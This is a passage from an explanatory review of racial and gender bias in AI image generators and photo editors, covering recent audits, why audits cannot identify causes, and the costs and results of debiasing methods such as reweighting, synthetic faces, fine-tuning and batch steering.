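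This avoids searching for a latent code, but the editor still redraws the face instead of copying it. A request for a chief executive doesn't mention skin, hair texture or nose shape. The photograph shows them, but the model also has to choose new clothes, background and lighting, and what it has learned from pictures of executives can affect the face as well. Balestri cites earlier work on generators guided by CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text. In that work, the generators lightened the skin in pictures of Black people when the prompt mentioned a national identity.

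### 5,040 edited portraits

Seo and colleagues tested three editors with downloadable weights: FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit. They used 84 portraits from FairFace, one for each combination of seven races, two genders and six age bands. Each editor applied the same 20 instructions to every portrait. Ten instructions gave the person an occupation, such as politician, cleaner or fashion model. The other ten suggested ageing, disability, illness or need, for example by placing the person where free meals are handed out. None of the 20 instructions mentioned race, skin tone or gender.

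According to the AI judges, whose scores exaggerate lightening, the editors lightened the skin in 62% to 71% of the pictures. The share was 72–75% for Indian and Black portraits, 54% for East Asian portraits and 44% for White ones. A race-change score of 3 ("ambiguous") or more counted as a change of race. Averaged over the three editors, this happened in 14% of edits of Indian portraits and 1% of edits of White ones.

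| | FLUX.2-dev | Qwen-Image-Edit | Step1X-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit succeeded | 92.0% | 93.9% | 74.2% |
| Edit mostly or wholly ignored | 6.2% | 3.0% | 21.6% |
| Average skin-tone score (3 = no change) | 3.70 | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| Race changed, all portraits | 13.4% | 9.2% | 8.0% |
| Indian | 18.5% | 8.8% | 14.2% |
| Middle Eastern | 17.9% | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Black | 16.7% | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| Latino | 15.1% | 14.2% | 11.7% |
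| Southeast Asian | 15.1% | 15.8% | 3.8% |
| East Asian | 9.6% | 5.4% | 1.7% |
| White | 1.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

White portraits changed least in every editor and East Asian portraits second least, but the group that changed most varied by editor. Step1X-Edit looks the safest overall, partly because it often failed to make the requested edit. If none of those failed edits changed the person's race, about 10% of its other edits did, slightly above Qwen-Image-Edit's rate.

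Some edits were good except that they also changed the person's skin tone and other features. When an editor turned a Black woman in her thirties into an executive, her skin went from deep brown to medium tan and her hair texture changed. An edit that turned an Indian man in his fifties into a surgeon also lightened his skin and narrowed his nose. Other edits didn't make the requested change. For example, a White man in his sixties who was supposed to become a housekeeper kept his professional clothes.

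Seo and colleagues say the results are consistent with a drift towards lighter or more White-looking faces. The race score measures only how much a face changed, not which group it moved towards, so this reading depends on the skin-tone scores and the examples. Such a drift would also explain the low rate of race change for White portraits, since a White face that drifts towards a White default stays in the same category. But the editors also lightened 44% of the White portraits, so some of the lightening affects every group, and brighter, studio-like lighting could cause it. The gap of about 30 percentage points between groups is better evidence of unequal treatment than the overall rate, though the judges were given each person's race with the pictures and may have looked harder for changes in some groups.

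The small number of people is a bigger problem. Each racial group has 12 portraits, and each editor edited each one 20 times. A single portrait whose apparent race changed in every edit would add 8.3 percentage points to its group's rate, and the highest average for any group is 14%. Lighting, background and clothing also varied between portraits. The differences between White portraits and the rest appear in all three editors, but the ranking of the other groups could easily change with different portraits.

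The 20 instructions were also unusual. Every portrait received all of them, so men and people over 70 had to appear in an area reserved for pregnant women. Seo and colleagues chose socially loaded requests to provoke failures, and warn against treating the rates as estimates for everyday use.

In a separate test of gender, 84% of FLUX.2-dev's pictures and 86% of Qwen-Image-Edit's matched the stereotype for the occupation in the prompt. But many of the prompts contained "he" for stereotypically male occupations and "she" for female ones, so the editors may have been following the text, which weakens the result as evidence about their defaults.

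### Describing the face in the prompt

If the editor changes features that the instruction leaves out, naming those features in the prompt might help. Seo and colleagues had a vision-language model describe each person's skin tone, face shape, eyes, nose, lips, hair and distinctive marks. They put this description before the instruction, asking the editor to keep, for example, "deep brown skin with warm undertones". They avoided racial labels because the labels might themselves trigger stereotypes.

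The results by race are for FLUX.2-dev, the editor that changed race most. Its average race-change score fell by 1.48 points for Black portraits, 1.23 for Indian, 1.08 for Latino, 0.88 for Southeast Asian, 0.79 for Middle Eastern, 0.56 for East Asian and 0.06 for White.

These numbers don't fit the paper's other results. The sample had almost equal numbers from each group, so the average reduction is about 0.87 points. But FLUX.2-dev's average score was 1.62 before the reduction, on a scale that starts at 1, so it could not have fallen by more than 0.62. The published reductions may cover only edits in which the face had already changed, but the paper doesn't mention this. Human raters also saw less change with the descriptions, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

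The descriptions also lowered the edits' success score by 0.43 points on the five-point scale. An editor that changes less of the picture usually preserves more of the face, so some of the improvement may come from weaker editing. Seo and colleagues also object to leaving this work to users, because the people whose faces change most would have to do most of it.

### Hats, haircuts and glasses

The evidence is less clear for more ordinary requests. In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) tested six editors on about a million images. They requested four successive changes to each celebrity portrait, involving hair, hats, glasses and head direction, then used face-recognition software to measure how much of the likeness remained.

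On the collection with skin-tone labels, Nano Banana (Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image) lost 22% of the similarity score on average and Qwen-Edit lost 45%. FLUX.1-dev, an older relative of FLUX.2-dev, lost 84%, which means the edited face was practically a different person's. FLUX.1-dev also did worse on darker-skinned people in every test, by about four percentage points. Qwen-Edit's scores differed by skin tone in some tests too, but it did worst on women, usually light-skinned women. For the other four editors, scores for light- and dark-skinned people always differed by less than three points.

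Nair and colleagues also counted unrequested changes, such as a new hair colour when the instruction concerned only the cut. All six editors made more of these changes to dark-skinned men than to any other group. Men have more facial hair for an editor to alter, which could explain a gap between men and women but not one between dark- and light-skinned men. However, the sample included only 16 dark-skinned men, all celebrities, and the AI model that logged the changes agreed with human annotators about 80% of the time.

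The count covers hair, beards, hats, glasses and pose, but not skin tone. An editor could therefore lighten every face slightly and still score well, as long as the recognition software rated the faces as similar enough. The study is good evidence that everyday edits don't always damage the likeness of darker-skinned people more, but it doesn't measure how often they lighten skin.

### What "a person" looks like

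Balestri tested free generation by asking Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 for photorealistic pictures of "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone". Each system made 400 pictures per prompt, or 3,200 across both.

| Label | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Latino | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Middle Eastern | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Black | 0.0% | 2.4% |
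| Asian | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Gemini produced no Black people in 1,600 pictures. Matching the Black share of the world population that Wei and colleagues use would have meant about 270. Leaving labelling errors aside, this result puts the true share of Black people in Gemini's output below about 0.23%.

Labelling errors matter here because Balestri used DeepFace, which Wei and colleagues found was right for 80% of generated faces sorted into four groups, compared with 88% for FairFace's classifier. The skin measurements suggest that Gemini's faces varied more than their race labels indicate. Gemini's average skin tone across the four prompts ranged from about 4.2 to 5.1 on the Monk scale, where 10 is darkest, while GPT's stayed around 3.5. Nearly 90% of GPT's faces fell into the two palest Fitzpatrick types. People might label some of Gemini's medium-toned "White" faces Latino or Middle Eastern.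 Make-up could also explain part of the difference, since 94% of Gemini's pictures showed women, and Balestri noticed that the systems often gave women blush, which darkens the measured colour.

The wording of the prompt affected gender much more than race. GPT drew men 99% of the time for "a human being" but only 28% of the time for "someone". Race hardly changed across the four prompts, so rephrasing a neutral request is unlikely to change a system's racial default.

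### Surnames, places and groups of people

Real prompts often contain hints about race. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) used 150 prompts with surnames, places and occupations that are especially common among White, Black, Asian or Hispanic Americans. They generated 100 pictures for each prompt and compared the racial mix with US census figures for that name, place or job. This is a fairer test than expecting the same mix for every prompt.

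Google's Imagen 4 Fast over-represented White faces the most, and its skin tones were lighter and less varied than those of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo or Flux Schnell. Its share of Black faces was also furthest from census figures for surnames and places. Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census overall but had the widest range of skin tones, so a generator can produce varied faces and still fail to match the population with a given surname or in a given place. Mucher and colleagues chose fast, cheap versions of each model, and the better versions may behave differently.

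*Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) found that pictures of groups from GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4 looked more diverse than pictures of one person, with software teams usually showing a mix of skin tones. This could happen even if the systems treat groups and individuals the same way. If each person had a 20% chance of darker skin, independently of the others, a team of five would be mixed 67% of the time, while 80% of single portraits would show someone with lighter skin. Comparing the share of darker-skinned people in both kinds of picture would show whether the systems treat groups differently.

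*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent audit, covering 27 generators, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8. Every prompt named a racial, ethnic or national group, so the results show how the systems draw each group on request, not what they draw by default. The two main models used to score attractiveness gave White faces higher scores than Black faces for every generator. Because those models could be biased towards White faces, Alvero and colleagues also ran them on real photographs. The gap was 0.23 and 0.38 standard deviations in the photographs, compared with 0.61 and 0.74 in the generated pictures. The generators therefore seem to widen the gap beyond what the scoring models alone would produce.

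### Angry, happy and frightened faces

A single word about emotion can change the racial mix. Across the eight systems that Wei and colleagues audited, the shares were:

| Prompt | White | Black | Asian | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No emotion | 49.0% | 8.0% | 26.3% | 16.7% |
| Happy | 42.7% | 19.2% | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| Sad | 72.7% | 2.7% | 10.6% | 14.1% |
| Angry | 63.1% | 13.1% | 2.5% | 21.4% |
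| Surprised | 83.9% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 6.8% |
| Fearful | 81.8% | 3.9% | 5.9% | 8.4% |
| Disgusted | 81.4% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 15.1% |

Wei and colleagues see a general link between negative emotions and White, male and older faces, but the pattern for race is less consistent. Surprise, which isn't clearly negative, produced the highest share of White faces. Anger increased the shares of both Black and White faces, and happiness more than doubled the Black share. "Sad" and "unhappy" produced nearly the same racial mix, so the shifts probably don't depend on a particular word.

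Audits that use only neutral prompts can miss these shifts. A company could adjust its system until "a person" gives a balanced mix, yet the system could still produce mostly White faces for "a frightened person". The shifts could also affect photo editing if asking for a sad expression makes the face look more like the group the model associates with sadness, but Wei and colleagues did not test editing.

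### Systems developed in China

If the default follows the training data, a model trained mostly on East Asian faces should draw East Asian people. Four of the eight systems Wei and colleagues tested come from China, and about 90% of the neutral portraits from one of them, Hunyuan, were labelled Asian. But Kolors drew more than 80% White faces, and Wei and colleagues report that most of the Chinese systems over-represented White faces. Qwen and Wan2.1 drew about 20% Black faces, more than the world share of 16.9%.

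The Chinese and Western systems produced similar racial mixes on average, but an average over systems as different as Hunyuan and Kolors means little. The comparison also had just four systems in each group, too few to detect any but very large differences.

To test whether English prompts explained the White faces, Wei and colleagues translated the neutral prompt into Chinese and ran it on the four Chinese systems. White faces were still over-represented. According to the main text, the White share rose in Hunyuan, Qwen and Wan2.1, while according to the supplement, the Asian share rose slightly in the same three. Both shares could have risen if those of other groups fell, but neither change brought the mix close to China's population. In Kolors, the share of women fell from 46% with the English prompt to 0.3% with the Chinese one.

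Even Hunyuan's default of drawing mostly Asian faces did not hold for angry faces. The eight systems together drew only 197 Asian faces among 8,000 angry ones, so Hunyuan's Asian share must have fallen from about 90% to below 20%.

None of this is a good test of whether the default follows the training data, because the developers have not published that data. A system from China may have been trained largely on pictures from the English-language web. Hunyuan may have been trained on mostly Asian faces, or its developers may have tuned it to draw them. Retraining the same model on different faces is a much better test, and Laszkiewicz and colleagues' experiment with face restoration showed that retraining can change which groups a model favours.

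### Why audits can't identify the cause

A developer's choices can change the racial mix of the pictures at several stages between the training data and the user's screen. Software may filter the training pictures for visual appeal, and Alvero and colleagues cite evidence that such filters rate pictures of some groups higher than others. Preference tuning then adjusts the model towards pictures that people like. Some services rewrite the user's prompt before the image model receives it, and may add details about the person depicted. The guidance scale can also change each group's share of the pictures.

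Image systems built in different ways can produce the same racial mix of faces. A system that draws 96% White people for "a person" may have been trained on pictures with that same share. Alternatively, its training pictures may have been 80% White and preference tuning raised the share, or 99% White and prompt rewriting lowered it slightly. Someone who can only send prompts and count faces can't tell which of these happened, but the developer could find out by running the same prompts with each stage switched off.

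Comparing successive versions doesn't isolate the cause either. Alvero and colleagues found that the automated attractiveness gap between generated and photographed faces shrank in newer releases from Midjourney and OpenAI, but the data, filtering, tuning and model design had all changed at once. Seo and colleagues likewise decline to attribute the changes made by the image editors they tested to the training data, the model's design or its settings.

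Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION, a collection of web pictures and captions that is open to researchers. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) counted how often men and women appear alongside different concepts in one version of the collection. These counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the concepts appeared with people who weren't white.

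### Captions and prompts that don't match

Even with open data, somebody has to decide which training pictures to compare with the output. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, show how much depends on that choice. They studied gender in 62 occupations, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, and measured

amplification = |% women in generated pictures − 50| − |% women in training pictures − 50|

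In one example, women appear in 25% of the training pictures of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones, an amplification of 15 percentage points. However, many training captions mention gender, while the prompt "a photo of the face of an engineer" doesn't. Women are 40% of the engineers in training pictures whose captions mention gender and only 10% in the rest, so the model's output matches the pictures whose captions resemble the prompt.

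The difference arises because people tend to mention what they find unusual. In the training data, 68% of the captions for female mechanics mention gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Leaving out captions with gender words therefore removes a larger share of the women than of the men from the comparison.

Captions differ from prompts in other ways too. A caption containing "president" may refer to the head of a company or a sports body, while a short prompt usually gives a head of state. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also picked out the 500 captions for each occupation that were closest in wording to the prompt. The average amplification for Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell with each correction:

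| Training captions used for comparison | Amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| The same, without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions closest to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Captions closest to the prompt, without gender words | 4.35 |

Matching the captions thus removes about two thirds of the apparent amplification. The rest varies by prompt, with only 1.11 points left for "a photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "a portrait photo of", about half of the original figure.

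Using the training captions themselves as prompts reduced the amplification to 0.68 points. Part of this agreement between the training data and the generated images is automatic, because a caption such as "female mechanic" specifies the gender, and the model's images matched the specified gender 98% of the time. For captions without gender words, the amplification was 2.05 points, which is a fairer measure and still small.

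The same thing could easily happen with race. Balestri cites a finding that CLIP, which also encodes the prompts for these versions of Stable Diffusion, is more likely to label white and male faces simply "person" and tends to label others by race or gender. Suppose 1,000 training pictures each show one doctor, 100 of the doctors are Black, and the captions mention race only for 50 of the Black doctors. Black doctors then appear in 5.3% of the 950 pictures whose captions don't mention race. A model that draws Black people 5.3% of the time for "a doctor" would seem to have nearly halved their share, although it matched their share of those 950 pictures exactly.

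Seshadri and colleagues did not test race, so the size of this effect for race is unknown. Someone who types "a doctor" still gets few Black doctors, whether the model amplified an imbalance or learned it from captions that treat white people as the ordinary case.

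## Ways to reduce the skew and what each one costs

Developers can try to correct the skew by changing the training pictures, the training procedure, the sampling or the prompt. Most remedies change how many faces of each group a model generates from scratch, and far fewer help keep a particular person's face intact.

### Collecting more faces

Adding pictures of a rare group can help with both problems, because it raises the group's share of the training data and widens the range of faces the generator can reproduce. Most of the restoration methods that Laszkiewicz and colleagues tested made fewer racial errors after training on the larger, balanced collection.

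The main obstacle is finding the pictures. Rahimi and colleagues say it is impractical to collect a large face dataset balanced across many groups. They add that the owners of several widely used collections, including MS-Celeb-1M and MegaFace, have withdrawn them for legal and ethical reasons. The rarest groups also need the most new pictures. Raising the share of Southeast Asian faces from ten in 20,000 to one in seven would take about 3,300 more, and these would have to vary in age, skin tone and lighting as much as the pictures of other groups do.

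### Making rare pictures count for more

A cheaper option is to keep the same pictures and change how much each one counts in training. In *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (2019), Choi, Grover and colleagues give each training picture x an importance weight:

w(x) = p_ref(x) / p_bias(x)

Each picture x is weighted by p_ref(x)/p_bias(x), where p_bias(x) is its probability in the skewed collection and p_ref(x) is its probability in a reference collection with the desired mix. If Black faces make up 4% of the skewed collection and 20% of the reference, and the two collections are otherwise alike, each Black face gets a weight of 0.20/0.04 = 5 and every other face gets 0.80/0.96 = 0.83. Errors on Black faces then carry 20% of the weight in the average error, up from 4%.

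This doesn't require race labels. A classifier learns to tell the two collections apart, and its estimate c(x) of the chance that a picture came from the reference gives the weight:

w(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x)) × (number of skewed pictures / number of reference pictures)

A skewed collection of 10,000 pictures would contain 400 Black faces, and a reference collection of 1,000 would contain 200. The best classifier would give a Black face a one-in-three chance of coming from the reference, which is odds of 0.5. Multiplying by 10, because the skewed collection is 10 times larger, gives a weight of 5, as before. Somebody still has to assemble the reference collection. If its photographs are also brighter than the others, bright pictures will get higher weights as well as Black faces.

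In tests on CelebA, including one with a 90/10 split, Choi and colleagues reduced bias by up to 34.6% on average compared with the baselines. They warn that large weights can make training unstable, though they didn't see this in their runs. Faces from the group with the higher weight were less varied.

The warning matters more for rarer groups. A common formula estimates how many equally weighted pictures would be as informative as a weighted set:

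effective number = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In a set of 10,000 pictures with 4% Black faces, weighting those faces to make up 20% of the total gives an effective number of 6,000 pictures. Raising their share to 50% requires a weight of 12.5 for each Black face and reduces the effective number to about 1,540.

If ten of 20,000 faces are Southeast Asian and the target share is one in seven, each of the ten gets a weight of about 286. About 31 in every 32 batches of 64 pictures contain none of them. When one appears, it supplies about 84% of the batch's total weight, so a single portrait largely determines that training step. Repeating the rare pictures instead of weighting them would spread their influence more evenly across batches, but the model would still have only ten people to learn from. Nicoletti and colleagues' theory predicts that a model starts copying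 pictures from rare groups early, and hundreds of repeats would probably make this worse.

Weighting therefore mainly corrects each group's share of freely generated images. It may also help with blurred portraits, because it makes the rare group more probable in the prior, but it doesn't give the generator any new faces to learn from.

### Filling the gap with synthetic faces

Developers could also use a generator to make pictures of the underrepresented group. Most of the evidence on this comes from training classifiers, where a synthetic picture only has to help the classifier choose the right label. A face generator trained on synthetic pictures would also learn to reproduce their flaws.

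In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where few of the blond people are men. They adapted Stable Diffusion to each combination of gender and hair colour and generated equal numbers of pictures for each. They trained the classifiers on those pictures, then retrained only the last layer on the real photographs.

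With ordinary training, the classifier was right for 47.8% of the group it did worst on. The best set of synthetic pictures raised this to 84.1%, but Group-DRO, a training method that concentrates on the group with the highest error, reached 88.9% without synthetic pictures. When the skew was extreme, with 99.9% of the photographs following the usual pattern, Group-DRO fell to 27.2%, compared with 81.8% for the synthetic pictures.

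Training on synthetic pictures can also make a classifier less accurate. Basu and colleagues tested gender classification on another face collection. When they adapted a separate image model to each group, accuracy on the worst group fell from 74.3% to 57.9%. They examined the generated faces for one group, girls, and found a narrow range of ages and looks. When they instead divided each group into clusters of similar pictures and adapted a model to each cluster, accuracy on the worst group rose to 76.0%. Mixing real and synthetic pictures in a single round of training also made the classifiers worse.

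Gupta and Brown (2026), in *When Generative Augmentation Hurts*, tested how many real pictures are needed for synthetic ones to help. They cut eight breeds in a set of cat and dog pictures to 20 or 50 pictures each, then added 500 synthetic pictures per breed. Without the synthetic pictures, the classifier was 12.8 percentage points less accurate on the rare breeds than on the others. Pictures from FastGAN, a GAN designed for small datasets, widened the gap to 15.4 points. Pictures from an adapted Stable Diffusion narrowed it to 11.1 points, but with only three training runs, that improvement could be chance.

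For breeds with 20 real pictures, FastGAN's output formed tight clusters apart from the real photographs, so it added hundreds of near-duplicate, unrepresentative pictures to the classifier's training data. Stable Diffusion's earlier training on a vast number of web pictures probably helped it. Gupta and Brown suggest that GAN pictures become harmful when the number of real examples falls below a threshold somewhere between 20 and 50. That threshold could be quite different for human faces, but a group represented by ten people is a poor basis for generating thousands more faces.

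Rahimi and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the latent codes of each group, a method that can generate any number of faces from a group with enough labelled photographs. But the generated people resembled one another more than the real people in the source collection did, as measured by face-recognition software. A dataset could therefore have equal numbers from every group and still show less variety than real photographs.

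### Fine-tuning towards a target

Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, changed a finished model instead of its training pictures. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 further on prompts for 1,000 occupations until the faces it generated approached a chosen mix.

At each step, the model generates a batch of 24 or 32 faces, and a classifier estimates each face's group. The training program then chooses which faces to change so that the batch meets the target with the least total change. If 28 of 32 faces are white and the target is a quarter white, it keeps the most clearly white faces as they are and selects the ones that are easiest to change to another group. A penalty applies when a face does not match its assigned group, unless the assignment is too uncertain. Further penalties keep the rest of the picture close to the original and the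 new face close to a real one.

To learn from a finished picture, the program has to calculate how each of about 20 sampling steps affected it. The exact calculation multiplies the steps' effects together, and the result becomes so large and erratic that training fails. Shen and colleagues solved this by treating the steps as if they were independent.

They merged FairFace's races into four groups: Asian, Black, Indian, and a combined group of White, Middle Eastern and Latino. They then measured the average difference in share between every two groups, for 50 occupations that the model hadn't trained on:

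| Fine-tuned to balance | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Gender | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Race | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Gender and race together | 0.16 | 0.09 |

A race gap of 0.42 would result if one group made up 88% of the faces and the other three made up 4% each. Because the test used only 80 pictures per occupation, a perfectly balanced model would still score about 0.06 by chance, so 0.09 is close to the best possible result.

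Balancing one attribute can skew another. Fine-tuning for race alone made the gender gap slightly larger. Fine-tuning for gender and race together reduced the share of people over about 40 from 20.2% to 14.7%. When the team added a target of 25% for that age group, its share rose to 24.8%, and gender and race stayed as balanced as before. The developer therefore has to list every attribute that matters, and will probably not notice side effects on any left out.

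The correction is also weaker on prompts unlike those used in training. For 40 occupation prompts taken from real captions, such as one describing a bartender at a named hotel, the race gap fell only from 0.39 to 0.30. Adding 150 such captions to the training prompts reduced the gap on similar captions from 0.37 to 0.19.

Training against a classifier can also teach the model to exploit the classifier's errors. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the network that generates the image, the model sometimes produced faces that the classifier labelled as one gender but that looked like the other. Skin texture also got worse. The team therefore recommends changing only the part that processes the prompt, which is how they obtained the results in the table.

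Each fine-tuning run took about 48 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. Fine-tuning changes how often each group appears in images generated from scratch, but the team didn't test whether an editor built on the fine-tuned model would preserve a person's face better.

### Steering a whole batch at once

d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026), in *Debias Anything*, leave the model unchanged and steer its pictures as they form. A user describes the groups in words and sets their shares.

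The method uses an image-text encoder, a network that turns both pictures and sentences into lists of numbers, so that a picture and its description get similar lists. For each group, it subtracts the list for a neutral sentence, such as "a photo of a person", from the list for a sentence that names the group:

direction = encoding("a photo of a black person") − encoding("a photo of a person")

After scaling, this direction represents the difference between the two sentences. A picture's score for the group measures how far its encoding points in that direction.

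The encoder works on clear pictures, but a face's gender or race takes shape while the picture is still mostly noise. Other methods give the encoder the model's current estimate of the final picture. Early on, that estimate is a blurred average of many possible faces, which the encoder handles poorly. Instead, d'Audiffret and colleagues train a small network, the adapter, to predict the encoding of the finished picture from the diffusion model's internal activity. They train it by adding noise to clear pictures whose encodings they have already computed.

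The adapter needs no group labels, and the same one works for any attribute. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, generating the training pictures took about six hours, and training then took 11 hours on one graphics processor.

During sampling, the method scores every face in a batch and assigns each one to a group so that the batch meets its quotas. Suppose the target is half Black and half white, and six unfinished faces have these scores, where higher means closer to "a black person":

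| Face | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.30 | −0.22 | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| Assigned to | White | White | White | Black | Black | Black |

Left alone, perhaps only F would have become a Black face. The method also picks D and E, which have the least distance to go, and recomputes the assignment at every step in case the scores change. With more than two groups, it chooses the assignment with the highest total score that meets the quotas. It then nudges each face towards its group:

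new guess = model's guess + strength × σ² × (slope of the score for the assigned group)

where σ is the current noise level and the guess is the model's estimate of the finished picture.

Strong nudges make the faces more alike. In examples from a model trained on celebrity portraits, balancing gender left every face looking straight at the camera. To counter this, the method adds fresh noise to its current guess and runs it through the adapter again. The second output is nearly the same as the first for a typical face, but tends to drift towards something more common for an unusual one. The diversity term rewards a large difference between the two outputs, which pushes the pictures towards less typical faces. In the example, this changed one man's picture so that his head was turned and he had a moustache.

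### How well the steering works

*Debias Anything* compares several methods that correct each group's share of the generated pictures. Balancing Act steers a batch of pictures with a predictor trained on labelled ones. Score Guidance uses a few example pictures of each group. Self-debiasing finds clusters in a model's output and evens them out, so nobody has to name the groups beforehand. DiffLens uses labelled pictures to find the features inside the network that carry an attribute, then edits those features.

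| Method | What it needs to know about the groups | Accepts any target share | Works with and without text prompts | Leaves the model unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | A classifier trained on labelled faces | Yes | No | No |
| Balancing Act | Labelled pictures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score Guidance | Example pictures, or text with weaker results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-debiasing | Nothing | No | Yes | Yes |
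| DiffLens | Labelled pictures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debias Anything | Sentences | Yes | Yes | Yes |

d'Audiffret and colleagues ran three of these methods on the celebrity-portrait model, with a target of half Black and half white faces. They report the distance from the target, which the table converts into the larger group's share. A lower FID is better.

| Method | Larger group's share | FID |
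|---|---|---|
| No correction | 93% | 62.8 |
| Score Guidance | 51% | 65.4 |
| Balancing Act | 63% | 52.0 |
| Debias Anything, mild | 60% | 52.7 |
| Debias Anything, strong | 51% | 58.0 |

Both versions of Debias Anything compared here include the diversity term. The strong version balanced the groups almost perfectly and had a better FID than Score Guidance. But its FID was about five points worse than the mild version's, and the diversity term recovered only 0.2 points of that loss.

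These scores need some caution because a method that draws the most typical Black and white faces may do well on both measures, while people in between hardly count. The celebrity collection has no race labels, so the team used the FairFace classifier and limited it to two labels, Black or white. For the FID reference, they took the 2,500 portraits that CLIP rated most similar to "a black person" and the 2,500 it rated least similar.

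For Stable Diffusion 1.5, they used prompts for four occupations and compared their results with published figures for other methods. The numbers are distances from equal shares, so lower is better:

| Method | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Balancing Act | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.544 |
| Shen and colleagues | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |
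| Debias Anything | 0.200 | 0.206 | 0.195 |

On race, Debias Anything and Shen and colleagues' method performed almost equally. Latent direction, another method in the full comparison, did slightly better, at 0.175, but needs separate training for each attribute. A distance of 0.195 is still far from an equal split, and would arise, for example, if one group made up 42% of the faces and the other three 19% each. DiffLens did much better on gender and age. Shen and colleagues' method probably did poorly on age because the tested version had no age target; their own experiment shows that fine-tuning can reach one.

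Debias Anything's FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, was between 110.6 and 114.7, compared with 120.1 for the uncorrected model and 161.5 for Shen and colleagues' method. The scores were computed against FFHQ, whose faces are mostly white, so part of a good score can come from keeping the imbalance that the methods are meant to remove.

Steering can't produce faces that the model is unable to generate. Male nurses were rare in Stable Diffusion's output and remained hard to produce even with steering. Correcting one attribute also changed others. For example, changing the share of people with glasses also changed the share of women. The quotas apply to a whole batch (100 pictures in the Stable Diffusion test), so a service that makes one picture at a time would need another way to meet them, such as choosing the group at random for each request.

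### Keeping the shares steady when users change a setting

A model that is balanced at one guidance scale may not stay balanced at another. Kim and colleagues tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that Shen and colleagues' method had balanced for gender at a scale of 7.5. Across scales from 2.5 to 12.5, the share of women in its images of an occupation still varied by 19.3 percentage points on average.

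Their remedy, StayFair, changes the empty prompt against which guidance compares the user's prompt:

new empty prompt = empty prompt + α × (direction from "female" to "male")

All the terms are encodings, and α sets the size and sign of the shift. In the earlier example of a singer, 4% of the faces were Black without a prompt and 20% with one, and guidance exaggerated that difference. If the new empty prompt also produced 20% Black faces, there would be no racial difference to exaggerate, and the share would stay at 20% at every guidance scale.

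To find α for a prompt, the method compares the shares at the lowest and highest scales and adjusts α until they nearly match. A quicker version makes five pictures at each of those two scales and looks up an α that worked for prompts with similar shares. On prompts that weren't in the lookup table, it reduced the variation in Stable Diffusion 3 from 9.9 to 8.6 points, while the full search reduced it to 7.8.

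For the fine-tuned model, StayFair cut the variation from 19.3 to 9.4 points. For FLUX.2 klein, it cut the variation from 15.9 to 8.4 points, with almost no change in picture quality. But at the worst guidance scale for each occupation, the share of women was still 36 points from an even split on average, down from 44.3. StayFair mostly removes the bias that guidance adds, so the bias already in the model needs another remedy.

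The results for race were weaker. In Stable Diffusion 3, the variation across scales fell from 20.2 to 16.0 points, and the average distance from equal shares fell from 48.3 to 45.1. One likely reason is that the method shifts the empty prompt along a single line between two groups, while guidance can change the shares of all four groups.

Kim and colleagues also adapted the remedy to classifier guidance by training the classifier to give similar scores to men and women. On CelebA, the variation in the share of women fell from 20.6 to 3.5 points for "smiling" and from 39.2 to 12.4 for "blond hair". The method keeps the gender mix close to that of the model's faces in general. Blond people in CelebA are mostly women, so the target mix for "blond hair" is more even than the mix in the training pictures, which is a correction or a distortion depending on the mix one wants.

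### Rewriting the prompt

The quickest remedy is to add words to the user's prompt. A service could change "a doctor" to "a Black doctor" or "an Asian doctor" at random, in proportions it sets. This needs no training, and it can correct each group's share of the faces generated from prompts if the model follows the added words.

Simple additions to the prompt have limits. Fair Diffusion, as Shen and colleagues describe it, adds "male" or "female" when it recognises an occupation in the prompt, but it can't help with occupations that aren't on its list. They also tested Ethical Intervention, which adds a general statement that people of any group can hold the job. It reduced the race gap only from 0.42 to 0.37, and it made almost no difference on prompts taken from real captions.

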